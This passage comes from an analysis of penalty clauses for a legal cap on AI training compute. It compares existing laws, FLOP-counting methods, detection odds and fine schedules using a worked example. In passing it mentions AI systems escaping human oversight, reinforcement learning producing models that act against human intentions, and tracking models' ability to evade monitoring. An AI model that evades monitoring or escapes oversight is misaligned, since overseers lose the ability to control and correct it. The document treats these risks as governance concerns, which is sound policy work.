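The developer could reduce the fine by training faster. If it rented ten times as many chips, it would finish the same training in a tenth of the time. The example assumes that compute costs the same per FLOP at any scale, so the developer would pay no more for compute, but the largest fine would drop from $1,800 million to $180 million. A legislature could also fine the developer for every day it keeps or uses the model. At $2 million a day, the fine would be $730 million a year, but it would be the same for a model trained with 10% more compute than the cap allows as for one trained with ten times the cap.

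*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Penalties could reach 20 years in prison in some cases. Individuals may fear prison however profitable a training run would be for their company. Whether the threat gives them a reason to keep a breach small depends on which violations carry the longest sentences. If a slight breach of the pause and a very large one both carried 20 years, an executive who had already committed the slight breach would not risk a longer sentence by going on to the large one.

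The bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Nobody can measure whether a developer has exceeded that limit by 10%, so it is hard to see how a court could match a sentence to the size of the breach. Cappelletti reports that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

California's Senate Bill 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, comes closer to a compute cap. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026 with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Becker said it would apply to the five companies moving fastest. The state's Office of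 Emergency Services would review the limit every quarter.

Accounts of the bill differ on what the state could limit. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes a cap on the compute used to build more capable systems and says the office could also set other compute limits. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) adds that the office could require developers to spend a minimum percentage of their compute on reducing risk. The office could act only after certain regulatory findings.

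None of these accounts mentions a penalty for exceeding the limit. The announcement on Senator Josh Becker's website, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, promises "accountability" but does not mention a penalty either. Other California bills introduced the same day would create criminal penalties for developers whose systems escape human oversight, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). These would not be penalties for exceeding the limit, because a system can escape oversight however much compute its developer used.

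If a law limits the share of compute a developer may use for self-improvement, the drafter of the penalty clause will have to decide how to measure the size of a breach. Suppose the limit is 20%. Company A has 10^27 FLOP available in a quarter and uses 30% of it for self-improvement, so it exceeds its limit by 10^26 FLOP. Company B has ten times as much compute and also uses 30%, so it exceeds its limit by 10^27 FLOP. A fine based on percentage points would be the same for both, although Company B's overrun is ten times as large in FLOP. A company could also bring its share back within the limit by buying more chips for other work, without doing any less self-improvement.

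Quarterly reviews could also make a lawful training run unlawful partway through, because a run can last longer than a quarter and the limit could be lowered in that time. The clause would have to state whether the old or the new limit applied, because that would determine the size of the overrun and any fine based on it.

The table compares the clauses and proposals whose penalties are known.

| Law or proposal | Status | Highest penalty | What raises the maximum |
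|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | More violations |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Repetition |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Turnover |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Training compute and repetition |
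| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed in 2026 | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order | Duration and defiance |
| Anthropic's proposal | Proposed in 2026 | A fine based on revenue | Revenue and repetition |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Proposed in 2026 | 20 years in prison in some cases | The kind of violation |

### Three clauses applied to the running example

Suppose a legislature enforced the cap in the running example with the clause from SB 53, the clause from SB 1047 without its harm condition, or a 3% ceiling like the EU's. The developer has a turnover of $20 billion and has not broken the law before. The table shows the highest fine for each breach, with the developer's expected net result in brackets. As before, the gains and the 50% chance of paying the fine are assumptions.

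| Size of the run | Assumed gain | SB 53 | SB 1047 | 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the cap | $30 million | $1 million (+$29.5 million) | $11 million (+$24.5 million) | $600 million (−$270 million) |
| 2 times the cap | $200 million | $1 million (+$199.5 million) | $20 million (+$190 million) | $600 million (−$100 million) |
| 10 times the cap | $1,000 million | $1 million (+$999.5 million) | $100 million (+$950 million) | $600 million (+$700 million) |

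The developer would train at ten times the cap under all three clauses. SB 53's clause would hardly affect its decision, since even a $1 million fine that was sure to be imposed would take only a thirtieth of the gain from the smallest breach. This is not a criticism of SB 53 as a transparency law, because a developer gains much less by leaving out a document than by training a larger model. But a legislature that added a cap to the law would also need to change the penalty.

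Letting the attorney general count an overrun as several violations would improve the result only slightly. If each 10^25 FLOP above the cap were a separate violation, the maximum fines for the three breaches would be $1 million, $10 million and $90 million. The fines would rise with the overrun, but they would still need to be 60, 40 and about 22 times as large to cancel the gains.

Of the three clauses, only SB 1047's raises the fine for a larger breach, but the rate is far too low. Each extra dollar of compute adds ten cents to the fine, or five cents on average if the developer has a 50% chance of paying, so the developer would treat the fine as a 5% rise in the price of compute. Between twice and ten times the cap, each extra dollar of compute brings a net gain of a dollar. The 30% rate for later violations would raise the fines to $33 million, $60 million and $300 million, but all three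 breaches would still be profitable.

The 3% turnover ceiling fails the incremental test completely if the Commission always imposes the maximum, yet it deters more than SB 1047's rising fine. A developer with only enough chips to reach twice the cap would obey the law under the ceiling but break it under SB 1047.

With a turnover of $2 billion, the developer would face a fine of at most $60 million under the 3% ceiling. That fine would only just cancel the gain from the smallest breach, and would leave an expected profit of $970 million on the largest. Cancelling the largest gain would take a fine of $2 billion, which the ceiling would allow only if the developer had a turnover of about $67 billion.

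### Discretion beneath the maximum

These calculations assume the highest fine for every breach, but officials can impose a lower one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that law's penalties as scaled to the severity of the offence. The European Commission must consider the gravity of a breach when it sets a fine, and a twofold overrun is graver than a 10% one. A clause that sets only a maximum fine therefore leaves officials free to create a graduated schedule below it.

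Business groups argued against SB 53 as though the maximum fine were the usual one. In a joint letter quoted in the California Legislature's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". They asked for 60 days to correct mistakes and for enforcement to focus on material failures. The penalty clause already lets a court impose a smaller fine for a trivial error, but it does not say how much smaller, and the letter shows that companies may plan for the maximum.

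Discretion over fines can discourage larger breaches if the maximum fine is high enough. The developer in the earlier example has a contract worth an extra $2,000 million that it can fulfil by exceeding the cap by 10%. Suppose it has only enough chips to reach twice the cap. If the Commission fined every breach $600 million, the developer would expect to make $1,730 million from the 10% breach and $1,900 million from reaching twice the cap, so it would choose the larger breach. If the Commission instead fined the smaller breach $80 million and the larger one $440 million, the developer would expect to make $1,990 million and $1,980 million respectively, so it would stop at 10%.

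This no longer works if the developer has enough chips to reach ten times the cap. The Commission could raise the fine from $440 million to at most $600 million for the largest breach, which adds only $80 million to the expected penalty, while the developer would gain another $800 million by going that far. However officials set the fines within the $600 million maximum, a one-half chance of paying limits the expected penalty to $300 million. Under SB 53, the limit is $500,000.

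The developer must also know how officials will use their discretion before it chooses the size of the run. Suppose it believes that the fine for any breach is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $600 million. The average fine is then $300 million at every size, so a risk-neutral developer will treat the clause as a flat fine of $300 million that it has a one-half chance of paying. The breach at twice the cap, which lost $100 million when the developer expected the maximum fine, now gains $50 million. If officials intend to fine large breaches much more heavily but don't say so in advance, they will punish the developer for a choice that announcing their intention could have prevented.

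Officials can avoid this by publishing a schedule of the fines they intend to impose for overruns of different sizes. They could still depart from the schedule for concealment or an honest mistake, as long as they gave reasons. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act can issue rules to implement it, but the attorney general must seek the main penalty in court, so a schedule from the office might not bind the judge. A legislature that wants developers to rely on the schedule can write it into the cap.

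Unlike a fixed schedule, discretion lets officials consider evidence about a particular developer's profit and treat an accidental overrun more leniently than a planned one. But officials who can raise a fine can also reduce it under pressure. A developer with good lawyers may expect to settle for well below the published amount, and so take the threat less seriously before it begins training.

### Penalties that rise with repetition

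The RAISE Act, SB 1047 and Anthropic's proposal all increase the penalty for developers that break the law more than once. There are reasons to punish repeat offenders more heavily, but these increases don't depend on the size of the breach, so a developer that commits one enormous breach is still treated as a first offender.

If New York used the RAISE Act's clause to enforce the cap, a developer that trained three models, each at 1.1 times the cap, could owe up to $7 million, with $1 million for the first model and $3 million for each of the others. A developer that trained a single model at ten times the cap could owe at most $1 million. Its overrun would be 30 times the first developer's combined overrun, but its maximum fine would be one-seventh as large.

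SB 1047's clause reduces the problem, because its penalties are percentages of an amount that rises with the size of the model. The three small breaches could cost $77 million in total ($11 million, $33 million and $33 million), and the single large breach could cost $100 million. But the developer with three small breaches could still pay about $26 million for every 10^25 FLOP above the cap, compared with about $1.1 million for the developer with the large breach.

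Both clauses therefore give a developer that intends to break the cap a reason to do so once, on the largest scale possible. The higher rate would apply only to its next violation, and a developer with a model roughly 20 months ahead of the cap could wait a long time before it needed to break the cap again.

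## Measuring an overrun and the chance that it is found

A penalty can rise with the overrun only if the regulator can measure the overrun, and it deters only if the developer expects the regulator to find the breach. In the running example so far, the regulator has counted operations exactly, and the developer has had a one-half chance of paying the penalty whatever the size of the overrun. In practice, two careful estimates of the operations used in the same training run often differ by tens of per cent, and a run at ten times the cap is probably easier to detect than one at 1.1 times the cap.

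### Two ways to count training compute

The architecture-based method works from the design of the model and the amount of training data. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

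C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, report that a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of only about 6%. They wrote the study as outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, so it does not state the Commission's position.

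The hardware-based method works from the machines:

C = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. The peak speed depends on the number format. A chip typically performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so an estimate that uses the wrong format can be out by a factor of two.

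Suppose a developer in the running example trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The architecture-based estimate is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 20% above the cap. The developer uses 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 60 days at an estimated 40% utilisation. The hardware-based estimate is therefore about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, or 4% above the cap. The two totals are within 16% of each other, but the first estimate gives an overrun about five times as large, so a fine proportional to the overrun would also be about five times as large.

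The two methods also need different evidence. For the hardware-based figure, the company that rents out the chips can confirm their number and running time. To check the architecture-based figure, a regulator needs the sizes of the model and the training data, which developers often keep secret. But the architecture-based method can assign operations to each stage of training, while the hardware-based method cannot separate training from other work on the same chips. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators accept averages for a whole cluster. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, so a separate log for each chip would be hard to review.

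### How large the errors are

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of about two, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. They consider differences of this size acceptable because compute thresholds distinguish between models that differ by factors of ten. They would also let developers omit operations that together make up less than 20% of the total from their detailed records. Under a cap, that allowance is twice the smallest breach in the running example.

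The study proposes averaging the two estimates, but its main text uses the geometric mean and its annex uses the harmonic mean. The choice can determine whether a developer has broken the law. If one method gives 0.72 × 10^26 FLOP and the other gives twice as much, the geometric mean is about 1.02 × 10^26, just above the cap, and the harmonic mean is 0.96 × 10^26, just below it. A law that averages the estimates therefore has to specify which mean to use.

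The European Commission (2025) covers both methods in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. It released the final guidelines on 18 July 2025 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). Developers may use either method as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30% (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). They must keep records of how they made the estimate (Mondaq, *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*).

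The table applies a 30% error in either direction to the three breaches in the running example.

| True size of the run | Range of estimates | Range of estimated overruns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the cap | 0.77 to 1.43 times the cap | None to 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 times the cap | 1.4 to 2.6 times the cap | 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10 times the cap | 7 to 13 times the cap | 6 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |

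The regulator could not be sure that the smallest of the three breaches had occurred. It could be sure of the other two, but its estimate of the middle overrun could vary by a factor of four and its estimate of the largest by a factor of two. The penalty schedule therefore has to allow for the most uncertainty just above the cap.

### When the developer has to give notice

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that it will. The guidelines apply this requirement to the planning stage too, because developers reserve computing resources well before a large run, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

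A notice that arrives two weeks after the developer reaches a cap would come too late. If the developer in the example takes 100 days to reach the cap and continues at the same speed, it will be at 1.14 times the cap by the time the notice is due. The regulator needs the planned compute before training begins and a running total during training.

Erben and colleagues suggest that developers give notice when they commit computing resources to the run. By then they have tested the design on a small scale and can estimate the total compute with confidence. The study's main text puts this point between a few days and two weeks before training starts, although its summary recommends notice three to four weeks ahead. A second report would follow when training ends, because the developer doesn't know the final figure until then. Early notice would also help a court distinguish an accidental overrun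 from a planned one. A developer that declares a run of 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP and finishes at 1.05 × 10^26 may have miscalculated, but a final figure of 10^27 would be hard to explain as a mistake.

### What to add together

Developers usually train a model in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Fine-tuning then uses smaller sets of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code. A cap that counted only pretraining would not limit the compute used in the later stages.

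New York's law counts the original run together with any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot avoid the law by changing number formats. Under a cap with the same definition, a developer that used 95% of its allowance for pretraining and then added reinforcement learning equal to 20% of the pretraining compute would end at 1.14 times the cap.

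The later stages of training now use enough compute to matter. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning added only about 1% to the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1, but that later training accounted for about 20% of the compute for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

In reinforcement learning, much of the compute can go into producing the examples rather than learning from them. Erben and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, or 540 times the roughly 10^11 FLOP used to train on it. They would count both, because the games depended on the model's state at the time and would have been much less useful for training another model.

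The experts would leave out abandoned experiments and the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could also learn from. But the AI Act's recital on cumulative compute lists synthetic data generation among the activities that improve a model, so a court might include it. If the developer in the example uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate reusable data, it complies under the experts' rule but exceeds the cap by 10% if a court counts the data.

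Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, raises a similar problem. The Commission's guidelines count the original model's compute as well as the compute used for distillation, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Erben and colleagues would count the compute the larger model uses to produce its outputs, but not the compute used to train it. Under the Commission's rule, a developer with a lawful model exactly at the cap could not distil a smaller version without breaching the cap, even if the smaller model was weaker. That result makes sense for a law that requires safety checks on related models, but the drafter of a cap might prefer to exempt versions that are less capable than the original.

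The law also has to specify who is responsible for a breach when one company modifies another's model. Under the guidelines, a company generally becomes responsible as a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If a compute cap used the same rule, a model could exceed the cap without anyone being liable for a fine. For example, the original developer could lawfully train up to the cap and a customer could then add 30%, which would bring the total to 1.3 times the cap but keep the customer below the one-third threshold.

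### Other quantities a limit could use

A legislature could limit the cost of training instead of the number of operations. SB 1047 used cost to set its fines, and a fine in dollars is easy to compare with a gain in dollars. But Erben and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the cost of a model includes salaries and failed experiments. They also cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute each year as the year before. At that rate, a fixed limit of $100 million would allow twice as much compute after a little over two years.

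A limit on benchmark scores would measure capabilities directly, so it would catch an unusually strong small model. However, developers know the scores only after training, the results change with the wording of the questions, and a model can score below its real ability. Scores also make it hard to compare the severity of breaches, since ten extra points may be trivial on one test and alarming on another.

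OpenAI suggested using perplexity as well in November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for using perplexity to compare models from different developers and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

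A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a compute cap because it does not permit stronger models when researchers find more efficient ways to pretrain them. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration appears to come from efficiency.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes OpenAI's figures and publishes Anthropic's own, but objects that perplexity does not register reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149,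 so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could make the measured loss worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track perplexity along with the finished model's capabilities, ability to evade monitoring and contribution to AI research.

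A FLOP cap that uses New York's definition partly avoids the first and third objections. Reinforcement learning counts toward the same cap as pretraining, so a developer can't escape the limit by moving compute between them. The developer can still put compute into whichever stage yields the most capability per operation, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

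In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say they would support such a limit, though they accept that developers could manipulate perplexity and that it covers only part of training. They expect outsiders to notice the worst manipulation, and they think a third party could fairly easily build a common test set. But auditors would have to read training code and data, and might find it hard to say what counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues also warn that developers would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit did not let them use, so a developer that broke it could catch up very quickly. For a penalty schedule, this means the gain from a breach would grow for as long as the limit lasted.

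Perplexity would also make the size of a breach harder to measure. At the rate Fogelson and colleagues calculated, a run at ten times the cap reduces a model's errors by only about 30%. A 1% mistake in measuring those errors would change the compute estimate by about 7%, which is most of the smallest overrun in the example. FLOP is the better unit for a penalty that rises with the breach, while perplexity or test results would be more useful as evidence that a developer has declared too little compute.

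### One maximum fine with different chances of paying it

As Shavell argued, equal fines can still provide marginal deterrence if the authorities monitor worse acts more closely. Mookherjee and Png (1992) and Louis Wilde make the same argument about a single maximum fine.

Suppose every breach of the cap carries a fine of $600 million, and the chances of paying it are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. These chances are assumptions, like the gains.

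| Size of the run | Chance of paying | Expected penalty | Net result for the developer | Fine that just cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the cap | 0.2 | $120 million | −$90 million | $150 million |
| 2 times the cap | 0.5 | $300 million | −$100 million | $400 million |
| 10 times the cap | 0.9 | $540 million | +$460 million | $1,111 million |

The fine passes the incremental test between the two smaller breaches, because the expected penalty rises by $180 million and the gain by $170 million. It would fail if the chance of detection were one-half at every size. Between twice and ten times the cap, the expected penalty rises by only $240 million while the gain rises by $800 million, so the developer trains at ten times the cap and expects to make $460 million. Better detection could not solve this, because the developer would still keep $400 million if it were certain to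 pay the fine.

The argument works with a higher fine of $2,100 million. The expected penalties are then $420 million at 1.1 times the cap, $1,050 million at twice the cap and $1,890 million at ten times the cap, and the fine passes both tests. The developer with a contract worth an extra $2,000 million would now expect to make $1,610 million, $1,150 million and $1,110 million respectively, so it would choose the smallest breach. It chose the largest when its chance of paying the same fine was one-half at every size.

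### Are large runs easier to notice?

A regulator could make large breaches more likely to be found by assigning more inspectors to them, although inspectors are limited in number. Large runs may also be easier to notice without extra effort, because they need more chips, more electricity and usually more people.

At 40% utilisation and 10^15 operations a second per chip, a developer running for 100 days needs about 29,000 chips to reach the cap, 32,000 to reach 1.1 times the cap, 58,000 to reach twice the cap and 290,000 to reach ten times the cap. A regulator that knew only the size of the cluster could hardly distinguish the smallest of these breaches from a lawful run. The largest would need almost three times as many chips as the Memphis cluster of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which reached 100,000 chips in July 2024.

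Erben and colleagues describe several sources of information about runs on this scale. Few companies own clusters large enough, and some announce their purchases. Cloud companies keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected. Regulators could ask chip sellers to report large sales, compare a declared run with its energy use, or look for undeclared data centres in satellite images. Employees could report a breach if the law protected them from retaliation, and a larger project probably has more employees who know about it. A regulator also has reason to investigate a model that performs far better than expected for its declared compute.

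None of this evidence comes from enforcing a cap, so it supports the direction of the assumed chances but not the figures. It is also weaker for the largest companies. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough for the largest run in the example. A company can lawfully use that many chips to train many smaller models or serve customers, so the regulator would have to find out how the chips were being used. Cloud records could help, but some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. About three-quarters of data centres are also outside Europe, and EU officials would need help from other governments there.

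Comparing the two counting methods would not reliably reveal a violation either. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues treat a gap as clear evidence of a violation only when it exceeds a factor of ten. The estimates could also agree and still be wrong if a developer gave false inputs for both methods.

### Spending on concealment

Arun Malik's work on avoidance gives another reason to doubt that the largest breaches are the most likely to end in a fine. Offenders can spend money to reduce their chance of being caught, and those with more at stake will spend more. A higher fine can therefore lead to more concealment, which uses up resources without preventing harm, so the highest possible fine is not always the best one.

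A risk-neutral developer would spend no more on concealment than the expected penalty it could avoid. Under the $600 million fine, that limit is $120 million for the smallest breach, $300 million for the middle one and $540 million for the largest. Suppose the developer at ten times the cap can spend $100 million to reduce its chance of paying from 0.9 to 0.5. Its expected penalty falls by $240 million, and its expected profit rises from $460 million to $600 million. The expected penalty is then the same at ten times the cap as at twice the cap, so the chance of paying no longer provides marginal deterrence between those sizes.

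With a fine of $2,100 million, the same reduction is worth $840 million to a developer. The developer with the valuable contract would now make $1,850 million at ten times the cap after paying for concealment, compared with $1,610 million for an unconcealed breach at 1.1 times the cap, so it would go back to choosing the largest run.

Concealment may not work this well. A larger run has more signs to hide, and the more people a developer involves in hiding them, the more people could report it. A drafter who doesn't know which effect is stronger should check the fines under both possibilities. The graduated fines used earlier, of $80 million, $440 million and $2,100 million, pass both tests if the chance of paying is one-half at every size of breach. If the chance is only 0.2 for the smallest breach, the expected penalty is $16 million and the developer makes an expected profit of $14 million.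 Fines of $160 million, $520 million and $2,200 million would pass both tests whether the chance of paying was one-half at every size or rose with size from 0.2 to 0.9.

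## Choosing how the penalty rises with the overrun

The graduated fines used so far cover only three sizes of breach, but a penalty clause has to cover every size. The drafter must therefore choose how the fine rises (the schedule's shape) and the quantity it rises with (its base), such as FLOP over the cap or the developer's turnover.

### Four shapes

A flat fine jumps once, at the cap, and then stays level. A stepped schedule jumps several times and stays level between jumps. Economists call each jump a notch. Under a constant rate, the developer pays the same amount for every FLOP over the cap. Under a changing rate, the amount per FLOP rises or falls as the overrun grows.

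The table applies one schedule of each shape to the running example, in which the developer again has a one-half chance of paying the fine, whatever the size of the overrun. The stepped schedule has one fine for overruns of up to 10%, a second for those of up to 100%, and a third for anything larger. The falling rate is $65 million for the first 10^25 FLOP over the cap, $40 million for each further 10^25 FLOP up to twice the cap, and $21 million for each 10^25 FLOP beyond that.

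| Schedule | Fine at 1.1 times the cap | Fine at 2 times the cap | Fine at 10 times the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fine | $2,100 million | $2,100 million | $2,100 million |
| Three steps | $80 million | $440 million | $2,100 million |
| Constant rate of $600 million per 10^26 FLOP | $60 million | $600 million | $5,400 million |
| Falling rate | $65 million | $425 million | $2,105 million |
| Fine that just cancels the gain | $60 million | $400 million | $2,000 million |

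A constant rate is easy to test. If the developer pays r for each unit of overrun and has a chance p of paying, the schedule passes the compliance test at size x when

pr > g(x)/x,

and the incremental test between sizes a and b when

pr > [g(b) − g(a)]/(b − a).

The smallest breach in the example brings in $300 million per 10^26 FLOP of overrun, the middle one $200 million and the largest about $111 million. Going from 1.1 to 2 times the cap brings in about $189 million per 10^26 FLOP, and going from 2 to 10 times the cap $100 million. The highest of these figures is $300 million, so if the chance of having to pay the fine is one-half, any rate above $600 million per 10^26 FLOP passes both tests. At exactly $600 million, the expected fine for the smallest breach only equals the gain, so the drafter would set the rate slightly higher.

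The penalty for the largest breach is then $5,400 million, although anything above $2,000 million would make that breach unprofitable. The excess gives some protection if the drafter has underestimated the gains. If all the gains were twice as large as assumed, the developer would do best under the constant rate by going to twice the cap, and would expect to make $100 million. Under the falling rate, which follows the assumed gains closely, it would go to ten times the cap and expect to make about $950 million.

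Steps are easier to explain to a court, but they fail the incremental test within each step. If the gain rises evenly between the sizes in the table, a developer at 1.2 times the cap, which already owes $440 million, can gain about $150 million more by continuing to twice the cap, with no increase in the fine. Under the constant rate, the same extension would add $240 million to its expected penalty. The top step has no upper end, so a developer that has passed twice the cap has no reason to stop. Adding more steps shortens the ranges over which the fine stays flat, and with enough steps the schedule is close to a rate.

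A rate that rises with the overrun suits accelerating harm but fits diminishing gains poorly. If the fine grew with the square of the overrun, a $60 million fine for the smallest breach would imply fines of $6 billion at twice the cap and $486 billion at ten times the cap. Starting lower to keep the top fines reasonable would leave small breaches profitable.

### What to base the fine on

FLOP over the cap is the most direct base for the fine, because the regulator has to count the overrun anyway to show a breach. A fine based on the cost of the extra compute gives the same result at first. In the example, 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, so a fine of six times the cost of the overrun is also $60 million, $600 million and $5,400 million.

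As compute gets cheaper, a fine based on the cost of the compute falls, while one based on FLOP stays the same. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year, the cost-based fine for the smallest breach drops from $60 million to about $33 million after two years. The developer's gain from that breach meanwhile rises from $30 million to about $34.5 million, because the developer pays less for the compute and can charge customers the same. The fine would have to be about $69 million to cancel this gain. The FLOP-based fine, still $60 million, would also be too low, but by much less. A modest yearly increase in the rate would correct it.

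The drafter must also apply a cost-based fine only to the compute above the cap. A fine set as a percentage of the whole training cost, as in SB 1047, jumps at the cap and then rises slowly with the overrun.

A fine can depend on both turnover and the overrun. At 3% of turnover for each 10^26 FLOP over the cap, a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would owe the same three fines as under the constant rate. A developer with a turnover of $2 billion would owe $6 million, $60 million and $540 million. With the same gains, it would train at ten times the cap and expect to make $730 million. As under the EU's 3% ceiling, the fine would be too small to deter a small company with a lot to gain.

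Basing the fine on the gain itself has a mathematical advantage. If the fine is m times the gain, the developer's net result is

g(x) − pm·g(x) = (1 − pm)g(x).

This is a loss whenever m is greater than 1/p, and the loss grows with the gain. The schedule passes both tests for any pattern of gains, including one that jumps when a model overtakes its rivals. With a one-half chance of paying, a fine of 2.1 times the gain would deter even the developer whose contract is worth an extra $2,000 million, which none of the schedules in the table can do.

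The gain is hard to prove. Much of it may arrive years after the training run as new customers, a higher share price or research that the larger model made possible. The developer controls most of the evidence and could move the profit into another product or company. If the regulator could prove only half of the gain, the multiple would have to be above 4. A legislature could set the fine at the FLOP rate or a multiple of the proven gain, whichever is higher. The developer would then know the minimum fine before training, and the regulator could ask for more when it found a contract like the one in the example.

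A fine could instead depend on the harm the model does. Polinsky and Shavell compare penalties for dangerous acts with penalties for the harm that results. A penalty for the act can be smaller, because it has to match only the average harm of all such acts, so someone with limited assets is more likely to be able to pay it. This favours basing the fine on the overrun, since a developer whose model caused a disaster probably could not pay for the damage.

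### Splitting and merging breaches

The penalty schedule can also affect how many breaches a developer commits. Let F(a) and F(b) be the fines for two separate overruns of sizes a and b. If F(a) + F(b) is less than F(a + b), the developer saves money by splitting one large overrun into two, and if it is more, by merging two into one. Under a constant rate, the two amounts are equal.

For example, if the fine were $600 million multiplied by the square of the overrun in units of 10^26 FLOP, a single run at twice the cap would cost $600 million. Ten runs at 1.1 times the cap have the same combined overrun but would cost $60 million. Under a flat fine of $2.1 billion per breach, the ten smaller breaches would cost $21 billion, so a developer that wanted several better models would have an incentive to put all the extra compute into one.

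The falling rate has a milder version of the same fault. The ten small breaches would cost $650 million, while the single run at twice the cap would cost $425 million. Under the constant rate, both would cost $600 million.

In practice, a developer could rarely replace one large model with ten small ones. Each small model would need 10^26 FLOP before its overrun began, so the ten runs would cost $1,100 million in compute, compared with $200 million for the large one, and none of the ten would be as capable. A developer is more likely to split one model's training into stages and treat each stage as a separate breach. It might train to 1.5 times the cap, pay the fine, and add another 5 × 10^25 FLOP the next year. Under the squared fine, the two overruns would cost $150 million each, for a total of $300 million, which is half the fine for going to twice the cap at once.

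A law can prevent this by charging the developer, at each new stage, the difference between the fine on the new total and the fine on the old one. In the example, the developer would then pay $450 million for the second stage and $600 million in total. This rule works however the penalty rises with the overrun, as long as the law treats a modified model as a continuation of the original and counts companies under common control as one developer.

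Polinsky and Shavell argue that a fine should cover the state's cost of imposing it as well as the harm, which is a reason to include a small fixed sum in each fine. If each case cost the regulator $5 million, it could add that amount to each fine. At a rate of $60 million per 10^25 FLOP, the addition is too small to encourage anyone to merge breaches.

### The cost of a measurement error

The regulator will sometimes find an overrun where there was none. A developer whose run was at the cap but was wrongly measured as 10% over would owe $60 million under the constant rate, $600 million under a flat fine of that size, and $2,100 million under the flat fine needed to deter all three breaches.

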